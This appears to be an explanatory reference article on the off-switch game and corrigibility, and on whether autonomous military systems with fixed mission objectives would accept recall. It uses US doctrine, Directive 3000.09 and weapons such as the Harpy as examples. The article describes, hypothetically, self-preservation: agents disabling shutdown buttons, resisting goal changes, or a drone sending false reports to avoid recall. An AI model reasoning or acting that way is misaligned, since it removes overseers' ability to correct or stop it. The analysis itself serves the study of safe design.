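# The off-switch game and fixed commander's intent: does a military system need to be unsure of its objective to accept shutdown?

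## What are the off-switch game and commander's intent?

The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of a machine and a person who can turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses it to work out when a machine that competently pursues a goal would disable its off switch and when it would leave the switch alone. The paper finds that a machine that is unsure what the person wants can gain by leaving the decision to that person, provided the person chooses reasonably well.

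In military doctrine, commander's intent is a commander's short statement of an operation's purpose and intended outcome. It guides subordinates when their orders don't cover the situation.

Both ideas apply to uncrewed military systems. Designers who expect jamming or distance to cut a system off from its operators may want to give it a fixed mission before launch, a sort of commander's intent in software, and have it carry on alone. Such a system might have no reason to accept a recall order, which is an order sent after launch to stop, return or shut down.

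### Why a fixed goal can make shutdown unwelcome

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is by somebody's standards. The expected utility of a choice with uncertain results is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a reconnaissance drone could fly low over a bridge, with an 80 percent chance of taking useful photographs (worth 10) and a 20 percent chance of crashing (worth −30). The flight's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. Staying on the ground is worth 0, so a machine that maximises expected utility would fly. Words like "belief" and "goal" are shorthand for numbers in such a machine's calculation and don't imply that it has feelings.

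A machine's prior belief is the set of probabilities it holds before any new evidence comes in. In the bridge example, these probabilities concern a fact, whether the drone will crash. A machine can also hold probabilities about what its human principal wants. It might be unsure whether the commander still wants the photographs now that a ceasefire has begun. This is called objective uncertainty, and much AI research leaves it out by having the machine take the designer's stated goal as given.

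Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves even if their goals look harmless. He called such a tendency a "drive", meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess, which should try to stay on because it can't play when it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the creators of the off-switch game, put the point more briefly on a lecture slide: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (Russell, 2017).

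In the coffee argument, the machine's goal assigns utility to delivered coffee. Shutdown before delivery reduces the chance of coffee to roughly zero, and disabling the off switch removes one way shutdown could happen. A plan that includes disabling the switch therefore scores higher than one that doesn't, unless disabling the switch also lowers the plan's score in some way. Even a machine otherwise indifferent to whether it runs would reach this plan, because it would preserve itself only as a means to delivering the coffee. This contradicts some critics, who have held that an AI would have no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody programmed it to preserve itself.

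The argument does need a machine that can find such a plan. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Corrigibility* that engineers can easily make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. Problems arise when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents that have no button. A missile that follows a fixed flight program considers none of these options, so it stops on command only if its engineers built it to.

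The same logic applies to changes of goal. An agent that maximises one utility function will, by default, have reason to stop its programmers from replacing that function, because the replacement would lead to worse results by the current function's measure. Soares and colleagues stress that this holds even if the agent has worked out that its current function is a mistake and that the programmers meant to give it the other one all along. For a military system, the worry therefore extends from recall to retasking, where the operators want the system to keep running but do something else.

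Their name for the missing property is corrigibility. An agent is corrigible, on their definition, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four requirements as a minimum:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
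- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any agent it builds must be corrigible too.

This requires much more than obeying a stop command. A drone that always turned back when told to, but sent false position reports so that nobody would think to recall it, would fail the second requirement. If the drone detected a fault in its radio receiver and neither fixed nor reported it, it would fail the third.

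### The players and their moves

Soares and colleagues started from an agent with a given utility function and looked for ways to adjust the function so that the agent would accept shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started instead from a machine that does not know the utility function it is supposed to maximise, because that function belongs to the human.

A model with this structure is called an assistance game or, in earlier papers, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. The human and the machine share one payoff, the human's, and only the human knows what it is. Lecture slides by Russell give three ingredients: the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what they are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. The machine knows whom it works for but is unsure what that person wants, so the person's attempt to switch it off is evidence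 about the machine's objective.

The off-switch game is about the simplest assistance game that has a switch in it. There is one human and one robot, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the pair stand for anything up to the human race and the sum of all AI systems. The robot has a single action in view. The human cannot write down her preferences completely and correctly, so the robot begins with only a prior belief about how good or bad the action would be for her. She, for her part, acts at least approximately in line with her preferences. The robot moves first and has three choices:

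- It can act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either switches it off or lets it go ahead, and if she lets it go ahead it does what it proposed.

The payoffs are just as simple. The action has the same value for the human whether or not the robot asks first. If the robot ends up off, the payoff is zero, whoever switched it off. There is no penalty for waiting or for disabling the switch, though the paper suggests adding one for disabling the switch as a possible extension. These are large simplifications, but they isolate what is being studied, because the robot's moves differ only in who decides and what that party knows.

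The robot has a reason to wait for the human only if her decision to press the switch depends on her preferences. If she presses it because she dislikes the plan, the robot learns something about its plan. Lightning can also shut a robot down, but it strikes good plans as readily as bad ones, so the robot would learn nothing about its plan from the strike and gain nothing by waiting for it.

The robot's third move is to defer, leaving the decision to the human and abiding by it. The game directly represents only the first of the four requirements for corrigibility. Its robot cannot lie about its plans or build a successor, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the game represents more complex situations that include deception and physical coercion.

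### Where a recall order fits

Few military flights literally follow "propose and wait". A drone on a six-hour patrol does not suggest each turn and wait for an answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe the robot's options more broadly, as preventing the human from switching it off, allowing her to, or switching itself off. On that description, a drone is deferring if it flies its mission with the receiver on and turns back when it receives a recall order. The operators can stop it, and it continues if they send no order.

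A drone would bypass its operators if it shut down its receiver, received the order and flew on, or chose a route behind a mountain to lose the signal. If an enemy jams the link, the drone has made no such choice, and the model as it stands has no move for this case.

Recall also comes later than the human's decision in the game, which is made before anything has happened. By the time a recall order arrives, the system is already under way and may have done some of the good or harm, so an open channel lets the human decide only about what remains.

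### Commander's intent in Army doctrine

Soldiers have long had to act without being able to ask their commanders what to do. Under the U.S. Army's approach, called mission command, a commander tells subordinates what result to achieve and leaves the method to them. The Army's doctrine manual, *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), traces this approach to the Prussian reforms that followed defeat by Napoleon. The reformers had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and responded better if they had the authority to decide.

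Commander's intent is the part of the order that makes this workable. The manual defines it as a clear and concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired military end state. With it, subordinates can work towards what the commander wants without fresh instructions, "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Commanders choose the format, but the intent may have three components:

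- The purpose is the broader reason for the unit's operation, in relation to what the higher commander is trying to do.
- Key tasks are the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of terrain or having a certain effect on the enemy. They are not assignments to particular units. Each comes with its own purpose, so that subordinates can still make sensible decisions when the plan stops fitting.
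- The end state is the set of conditions that the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. It may describe the friendly force in relation to the enemy, the terrain and civil considerations.

All of this should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders prepare it themselves and, when possible, deliver it face to face so that listeners can clear up anything they don't understand.

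Disciplined initiative is the subordinate's role in this arrangement. Soldiers follow their orders and the plan until they realise that these no longer suit the situation. They then act on their own to achieve the intent, and report to the commander when they can. The manual makes this a duty. Its example is the night of July 9-10, 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots scattered American paratroopers far from their drop zones in Sicily. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces and communications lines they found nearby instead of spending hours trying to regroup, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure.

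Under the manual, subordinates must depart from their orders when they cannot reach the commander, or when an opportunity will not last long enough to ask. In case of doubt, they should act if they can do so within the intent. But if time permits, they should also tell the commander about the new situation and the course of action they recommend. Wherever they can, subordinates announce what they are about to do and then go ahead unless the commander expressly forbids it. This closely resembles the third move of the off-switch game, except that under the manual silence counts as consent.

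The commander keeps the right to intervene after issuing mission orders. Commanders remain responsible for what their subordinates do, check on them, give further direction, and adjust the operation as the situation changes. The manual reprints an exchange from the American Civil War that shows both a subordinate's freedom and a commander's supervision. In April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman what work he wanted done against the Confederate army in Sherman's path and left him "free to execute it in your own way", but in the same letter he asked to see Sherman's plan of operation as early as possible.

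So for human subordinates the intent is incomplete on purpose. A commander cannot cover every village or broken bridge in a paragraph, and the U.S. Army relies on training, common doctrine and mutual trust to supply the rest. A subordinate who fills the gaps is estimating what the commander would want and can get it wrong, so in the game's terms some uncertainty about the objective remains. A later order settles such a point and can also change the aim itself. Subordinates may depart from old orders that no longer fit the situation, but that does not give them a general right to refuse a recall that has just arrived from a commander they can contact.

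A preloaded mission objective is narrower than commander's intent. It consists of the goals, target descriptions and limits that people put into a system before launch and that the system then treats as settled. It can reproduce the part of commander's intent that a subordinate uses to know what to keep working towards when nobody answers. It does not automatically include the rest, in particular the understanding that the words were only a sketch of what the commander wanted and that the commander may revise them. Designers who fix the objective so that the system is reliable out of contact may also remove the doubt that makes the machine willing to defer in the off-switch game.

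## Why does an agent unsure of its objective let itself be switched off?

When an agent doesn't know what a person wants but she does, it can gain by letting her decide whether it acts. Deferring avoids a harm if she would want the action stopped, and the agent loses nothing if she would want it to go ahead. The off-switch game formalizes this argument, and the proof uses little more than averages.

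### The payoffs and the incentive to defer

Let U stand for the value to the human of the action that the robot has in view. She knows U, while the robot has only a set of probabilities for it. The payoffs are as follows:

| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if she would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

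Setting the value of being off to zero doesn't restrict the model, because the choices of an agent that maximises expected utility depend only on differences in utility between outcomes. U therefore measures how much better or worse the action is than being off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Greek letter Δ (delta) for the robot's incentive to defer. It is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the robot's best choice without the human:

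Δ = E[value of deferring] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E[U] is the expected value of U under the robot's probabilities. The second term is the larger of E[U] and 0 because a robot that can't ask will act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative. Deferring is the best of the three moves when Δ is positive, and the robot does better by deciding alone when Δ is negative.

Suppose the drone on the reconnaissance flight over the bridge is now sure to survive but unsure what the commander wants. There is an 80 percent chance that she still wants the photographs (U = 10) and a 20 percent chance that a ceasefire has begun and she would hate to see a drone break it (U = −30). E[U] is 2, so a drone that couldn't ask would fly. If it asks, she allows the flight in the first case and stops it in the second, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Δ is 8 − 2 = 6.

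In the earlier version of this flight, the same numbers described the risk of a crash. If the commander can't predict a crash any better than the drone can, she will approve a flight worth 2 on average, which the drone would have made without her. Δ is then zero, because the drone gains from deferring only when the human can resolve its uncertainty.

This also explains why AI researchers could leave objective uncertainty out for so long. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world, the agent can replace a range of possible objectives with their average without changing its behavior. A drone certain that the flight is worth 2 would fly, and so would a drone that sees an 80 percent chance that it is worth 10 and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −30, because the average is also 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that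 this equivalence holds only if the agent can't learn more about its objective. When a human can switch the agent off, it can learn more from whether she does.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

The main result, Theorem 1 of the paper, concerns a rational human who knows U. "Rational" has a narrow meaning here: she allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. The theorem has two parts:

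- Δ is never negative, so deferring is always at least as good as the robot's other moves.
- If the robot gives some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero, Δ is strictly positive and deferring is the only best move.

The proof compares deferring with each alternative. When U is zero or more, acting at once gives the same result as deferring, because the human would have allowed the action. When U is negative, acting causes harm, while deferring gives zero. The expected advantage of deferring over acting is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of that harm, which can't be negative.

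If U is zero or less, deferring and switching off both yield zero. If U is positive, deferring yields U, while switching off still yields zero. So the expected advantage of deferring over switching off is the probability that U is positive multiplied by its average value when positive, which can't be negative either.

Δ compares deferring with the better of the two alternatives, so it equals the smaller of the two advantages:

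Δ = min{P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]} ≥ 0

P means "the probability that" and the vertical bar means "given that". If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, both products are greater than zero, so the smaller one is too, which completes the proof. For the drone, the products are 0.2 × 30 = 6 and 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the smaller is the 6 found above.

The theorem rules out excessive caution as well as defiance. A robot that expects its action to do harm on balance would switch itself off if it had to decide alone, but when a rational human is available, it does better to ask her, because she may want the action after all. So a drone that began to doubt its mission would ask its commander before abandoning it.

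All of this holds whatever the shape of the robot's belief. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, split the expected value of acting into a gain and a loss, each with a probability and an average size. Deferring to a rational human keeps the gain and removes the loss. They also note that the human's choice depends only on whether U is positive or negative. A commander deciding whether to stop a flight only needs to know whether it would be worse than no flight, not how much worse.

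For the same reason, some kinds of objective uncertainty create no incentive to defer. Suppose a drone is unsure whether its mission is worth 5 or 500 to the commander. She would let the drone continue in either case, so Δ is zero. A military system would therefore have this reason to accept a recall order only if it gave some probability to the commander preferring that it stop, which takes more than leaving the mission's priorities open.

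A random stop, like the lightning strike, gives the drone no reason to defer. If the commander tossed a coin to decide whether to stop the drone over the bridge, deferring would be worth 1, half the 2 that the drone would get by flying without asking.

### The link to Good's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem on the value of information, for which I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's proof to a puzzle that A. J. Ayer raised about a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything else known about the race. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the probability based on more evidence, since both can be correct relative to their evidence.

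Good's answer was that more evidence leads to better choices on average. He considered an agent that can either choose among several acts now or make a free observation first and choose afterwards. An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act for every way the observation might have turned out. An agent that waits can pick the best act for each result separately. It could still pick the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse. In symbols:

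Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Here f(j, k) is act j's contribution to expected utility from cases where the observation has result k. The left side adds up the value of the best act for each result. The right side is the highest total that any single act achieves across all results. The two sides are equal only if one act is best for every result, in which case observing makes no difference to the choice.

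In the off-switch game, the observation is the human's decision. The drone's numbers fit Good's formula like this:

| Act | Contribution if the commander allows the flight | Contribution if she stops it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × (−30) = −6 | 2 |
| Stay off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better act for each decision | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Choosing now is worth 2, the better of the first two totals. Observing first is worth 8, so the difference, Δ, is 6. Torsell finds versions of the theorem that predate Good's paper in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

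The two theorems don't match perfectly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) points out that Good's agent can choose any act after the observation, whereas a robot that defers has to abide by the human's answer. This makes no difference if the human is rational and knows U, because a robot that learned she wanted it stopped would conclude that U was negative and would choose to be off anyway. But if her answer might be mistaken, a robot could want to hear it without wanting to be bound by it.

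Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by conditionalization. This means that when it receives evidence, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned to each possibility given that evidence. Neth argues that real AI systems may not meet these conditions and might then prefer not to learn.

### How confidence shrinks the incentive

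In an example from Russell, which Neth retells, an AI assistant named Rob has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. The average is 10, so Rob would book the hotel if it couldn't ask her.

If Rob proposes the booking first, Alice approves it whenever its value to her is at least zero. This happens in 60 percent of cases, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the other 40 percent she says no and the payoff is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. Booking outright is worth 10, so Δ is 8. The formula from the proof gives the same answer, because the average harm in the 40 percent of cases where she would dislike the hotel is 20, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

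A robot that was more confident of Alice's approval would have less to gain by asking. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, makes it easy to see how much less. Its mean μ (mu) is the robot's best estimate of U, and its standard deviation σ (sigma) is a measure of how widely the robot's belief spreads around that estimate. With a rational human, the incentive is:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ)

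The symbol |μ| means μ without any minus sign. The functions φ and Φ (small and capital phi) describe the standard bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. φ(x) is its height at x, and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x, which is the probability of a value below x. When μ is positive, Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability the robot assigns to U being negative.

Decision analysts have long used the same formula. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits it to Robert Schlaifer's work of 1959 and applies it to an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company's belief about the well's value follows a bell curve centred on $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and not drilling is worth nothing. Perfect information, which would reveal the well's true value, would be worth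 $3.96 million to a company that cares only about the average outcome. Alice's yes or no is worth as much to Rob as perfect information, because Rob has only two outcomes to choose between and so needs to know only the sign of U.

The following table holds μ at 1 and narrows the spread. The figures are this reference's own calculation and assume a rational human.

| σ | Robot's probability that U is negative | Average harm if U is negative | Δ |
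|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.0042 |
| 0.25 | 0.0032% | 0.056 | 0.0000018 |

The top row shows the oil well in units of $10 million. Between σ = 1 and σ = 0.25, Δ falls by a factor of about 47,000, mostly because the probability of harm drops about 5,000-fold. The average harm if the action turns out to be harmful also gets about nine times smaller. Raising the estimate μ lowers Δ too. With σ held at 1, Δ falls from 0.40 when μ is 0 to 0.083 when μ is 1 and 0.0085 when μ is 2. Δ falls in the same way as μ becomes more negative, because the robot grows more confident that it should be off.

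But the incentive to defer, Δ, never becomes negative, so confidence alone gives the robot no reason to disable its switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that the reasoning holds even for a robot highly confident that its action is good for the human. In the bottom row, the robot puts the odds of harm at about 1 in 32,000, and deferring is still its best move. A normally distributed belief always leaves some probability below zero, so Δ can approach zero without reaching it. Even if the robot ruled out harm entirely, Δ would be exactly zero, and the robot would be indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational human.

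Confidence makes the robot's incentive to ask so small that a minor drawback can outweigh it. If asking lowered the payoff by a thousandth of a unit, the robot with σ = 0.5 would still ask, because its incentive is about four times that loss, while the robot with σ = 0.25 would act without asking. A rare mistake by the human could have the same effect.

In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less confident than its evidence warrants strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot served customers drawn from a known population and got a noisy indication of what each one wanted. It was most valuable to them when its uncertainty matched what a correct reading of the evidence would give. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. At the extreme, a robot with no idea what the customer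 wants can't choose a sensible action to propose.

### What the proof assumes

The robot in the game has no interests of its own, because its payoff is the human's. The proof also needs five further assumptions, and each is open to question for a military system:

- **The human is right.** She stops the action exactly when U is negative. If she sometimes errs, the robot has to weigh her mistakes against its own, and Δ can become negative.
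- **Asking is free.** The action is worth the same after the human has answered as it was before. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that the game's main results depend on this. A drone that waits for permission may lose its target or its fuel.
- **There is one round.** The robot decides once, and the human's decision is its only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of other sources as a condition of the result in its own right.
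- **The human knows what the machine knows.** In the original game, the robot has no private information that bears on U. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine with such information sometimes does best by acting without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.
- **The machine's beliefs are sound.** Δ depends on the robot's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If its designers gave no probability to the human wanting it stopped, Δ is zero however much she wants to stop it.

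## What do armed forces load into an autonomous system before a mission?

Before launch, people can load an autonomous weapon with a goal, limits on where and when it may act, permission to do some things without asking, and instructions for what to do if it loses contact. Only the goal is an objective in the off-switch game's sense. Commanders can therefore decide much in advance without giving the weapon any reason to resist a recall order.

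### The four parts of a mission package

A preloaded mission objective, in the broad sense of everything the system treats as settled, mixes these parts together. The reconnaissance drone over the bridge shows how they differ:

| Part | Example for the drone | Role in the off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Photograph the bridge | Gives the action its value, U |
| Constraints | Stay within 20 kilometers of base, return by 18:00, photograph only military traffic | Rule out some actions, whatever their value |
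| Authority | Choose any route, but ask before crossing the river | Settles when the drone may act at once and when it must defer |
| Fallbacks | Fly home after ten minutes without a signal | Fix the response to a lost link, for which the game has no move |

Unlike constraints, authority and fallbacks, an objective ranks outcomes, which is why it could give the drone a reason to avoid recall. A constraint such as a boundary rules out routes before the drone compares them, and a fallback sets the action for a given condition regardless of how the objective would rank the result.

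Engineers can blur the distinction between objectives and limits. Suppose they subtract 5 points from the drone's score for crossing the boundary instead of making the boundary a hard limit. If the photographs earn 10 points and the only good view is from outside the boundary, the drone will cross it. The boundary has become part of the objective because the drone weighs it against the photographs. Target descriptions are also hard to classify, because "enemy radar" can be both a weapon's objective and the only thing it may hit.

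In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt imagines how a commander might one day brief an AI, listing objectives, such as securing a building, separately from constraints, such as causing no harm to civilians.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not apply to the unarmed drone over the bridge. It also excludes mines and cyber capabilities.

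Its main clause on intent requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and any other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before going on. In the off-switch game's terms, the weapon must then switch itself off or defer rather than act at once. If the link to the operator is down, it can't obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

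But the clause takes effect only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. The machine receives something closer to a time limit and a map, while the intentions themselves remain in people's heads. If a ceasefire begins while a weapon is still inside its permitted area with an hour left to run, the commander will want it to stop, but nothing in this clause would make it do so.

The equivalent clause in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive mentioned only a timeframe. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, pointed out that the geographic limit was new. Scharre also noted that testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but now only has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Another change made the rule stricter. In 2012, a weapon that could not keep to its timeframe had to "seek" an operator's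 input before continuing. Since 2023 it has had to "obtain" that input, so an unanswered request, which might have satisfied the old wording, is no longer enough.

Other provisions deal with stopping a weapon manually. The interface must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. For weapons that use AI, a Department of Defense ethical principle also requires designers to preserve the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior. The directive also recognizes a class of "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The general definition of an autonomous weapon does not include this power, and no clause requires operators to be able to communicate with a weapon throughout its flight.

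The directive also has no separate rule for a lost link. Its glossary lists degraded communications and jamming as possible causes of a "failure", alongside coding errors and human error. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, not getting the risk as low as possible by never engaging a target. The people who design and approve each system therefore choose whether it flies home, circles or continues the mission when the link is lost.

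For many autonomous weapons, those people include three senior officials, who must approve the system before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the system will end an engagement or get further input when it can't keep to its limits. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised defenses that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

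### Weapons that need no link

The Harpy, a loitering munition made by the Israeli company IAI, shows how far constraints can replace communication. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, describes the weapon. Once active, the Harpy flies over a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source and explodes. It doesn't need a link to a remote operator to choose or attack a target, but its design prevents it from exceeding a set time limit or leaving a set area.

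The Harpy's mission package contains a target description, tight constraints and full authority to strike. It needs no fallback for a lost link, because the weapon never depended on the link. The time limit will end the mission, but only at a moment that somebody chose before launch. Enemark is concerned about the period between launch and that moment, when the Harpy apparently won't deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar, and operators apparently can't always deactivate it remotely.

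The Harpy is hard to stop because it lacks a dependable way to receive an order. Nothing in Enemark's description suggests that it weighs the benefits of ignoring one, as the robot in the off-switch game does. Making the Harpy less sure of its objective would not fix this communication problem.

Constraints have also limited the damage from a weapon that spread beyond its intended target. Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries in 2010. According to Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026), Stuxnet's designers built in several safeguards that kept it from causing collateral damage. The Russian worm NotPetya, which had no such safeguards, spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage.

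Other systems hand control back to people instead. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed vessel made by Ocius, carries out surveillance at sea. As Devitt describes it, the vessel travels autonomously until it needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision, and a remote operator then takes over. Its package gives it authority over only the uneventful parts of the voyage. This can work only while the vessel has a communications link to the operator.

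### Britain's definition of autonomy

The Harpy fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but probably not the one the British government used when Enemark gave evidence. That definition required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and able to decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight and control. Enemark thought it would cover only weapons controlled by a highly sophisticated future AI. The narrow definition presumably allowed the Ministry of Defence to promise that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Enemark urged the government to move closer to the American definition.

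Britain's definition nonetheless includes an understanding of intent, which the mission package leaves out. A weapon can obey a time limit and a boundary without understanding why the commander chose them. A system that understood intent, as the U.S. Army expects a subordinate to, could notice that its instructions no longer served their purpose. It would be harder to test, though, because its behavior would depend on how it interpreted what the commander wanted.

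More recent British policy emphasises people. A Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The disagreement over terms has continued elsewhere. Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Why designers settle the mission before launch

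Jamming is the most obvious reason to load instructions before a mission. A weapon that needs instructions during the mission becomes useless if the enemy can block them, and Directive 3000.09 requires testing against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

Very fast and very slow missions can also make human control difficult. Devitt points to weapons that fire at incoming missiles before a person could understand what was happening. CNAS expects drone swarms to overwhelm human defenders, who will then hand more decisions to their own machines. An operator watching an uncrewed submarine crawl across the ocean floor for weeks will stop paying attention, and Devitt doubts that such a person is really in control.

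Testing and legal review are also reasons to fix the mission in advance, because a system that revised its interpretation of the mission while operating could do something nobody had tested or approved. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must look for unanticipated behavior, and they may have to test a system again when it acquires a new operating state. If its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those already approved, the senior officials must review it again. Lawyers must review the weapon before development and again before fielding.

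These reasons apply more strongly to constraints and authority than to the objective. It is easier for an inspector to check that a weapon turns back at a boundary than to check that its score for every possible outcome matches the commander's wishes. A settled mission can also still be changed later. Before fielding a system, the Department of Defense requires evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

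The case against settling too much in advance is that wars don't follow plans. Devitt gives the example of the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Devitt also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that people must be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene in time and deactivate them. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

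Keeping a person involved doesn't guarantee good decisions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft, both times with humans in the loop. CNAS attributes the shootdowns partly to automation that left the operators without a proper understanding of what the system was doing. After the second one, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion.

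Jamming and speed explain why a weapon may have to continue without fresh orders, but not why it should ignore an order that gets through. A designer can give a weapon broad authority to act alone and still require it to obey any recall it receives, provided that it has a receiver and is built to respond.

### Devitt's advance control directives

For missions on which people can't intervene, Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a formal document that would set out what an autonomous system may do during a specified period out of contact. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later can't decide for themselves.

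Commanders would prepare the document through what Devitt calls advance control planning, working through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and operational experts. The simulation would slow down fast missions and speed up slow ones so that people could consider each decision at a human pace. The team would then decide the system's options, the conditions that trigger each one and the sequence of actions. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor readings with the simulated scenarios and choose among the authorized responses. It would also keep a record and deliver it to the commander once communications resumed.

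The suggested contents cover all four parts of a mission package. The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk are part of the objective. Authorized mission types and their parameters set the constraints and authority, and instructions for a damaged vehicle are a fallback. The document would also record who is responsible for each function, so that investigators could trace a bad outcome to the manufacturer or the commander. The list has no separate entry for revoking the directive after launch, although the safety procedures could cover this.

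Such a directive would be very different from a brief statement of commander's intent. Devitt expects orders for machines to be more analytical than orders for people, with many more options and authorized paths through different situations. The machine could not go back on the agreement or depart from the authorized actions.

Devitt concedes that in medicine, advance care directives have helped in some cases, such as with dementia patients, but much evidence fails to link them to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change quickly as a patient's condition changes, and patients and doctors struggle to foresee every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt answers that engineers can restrict a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. The less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Devitt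 argues that any weapon whose use is justified should have an advance directive, but doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

The analogy also fails for recall. An advance care directive takes effect because the patient can no longer decide, but a commander who loses contact with a drone still can, and may have learned something that changes the mission entirely. The directive would preserve the commander's judgment from before the launch, but it couldn't convey a new one.

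### US policy in late 2026

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due by September 3, but it is unclear whether the department met the deadline.

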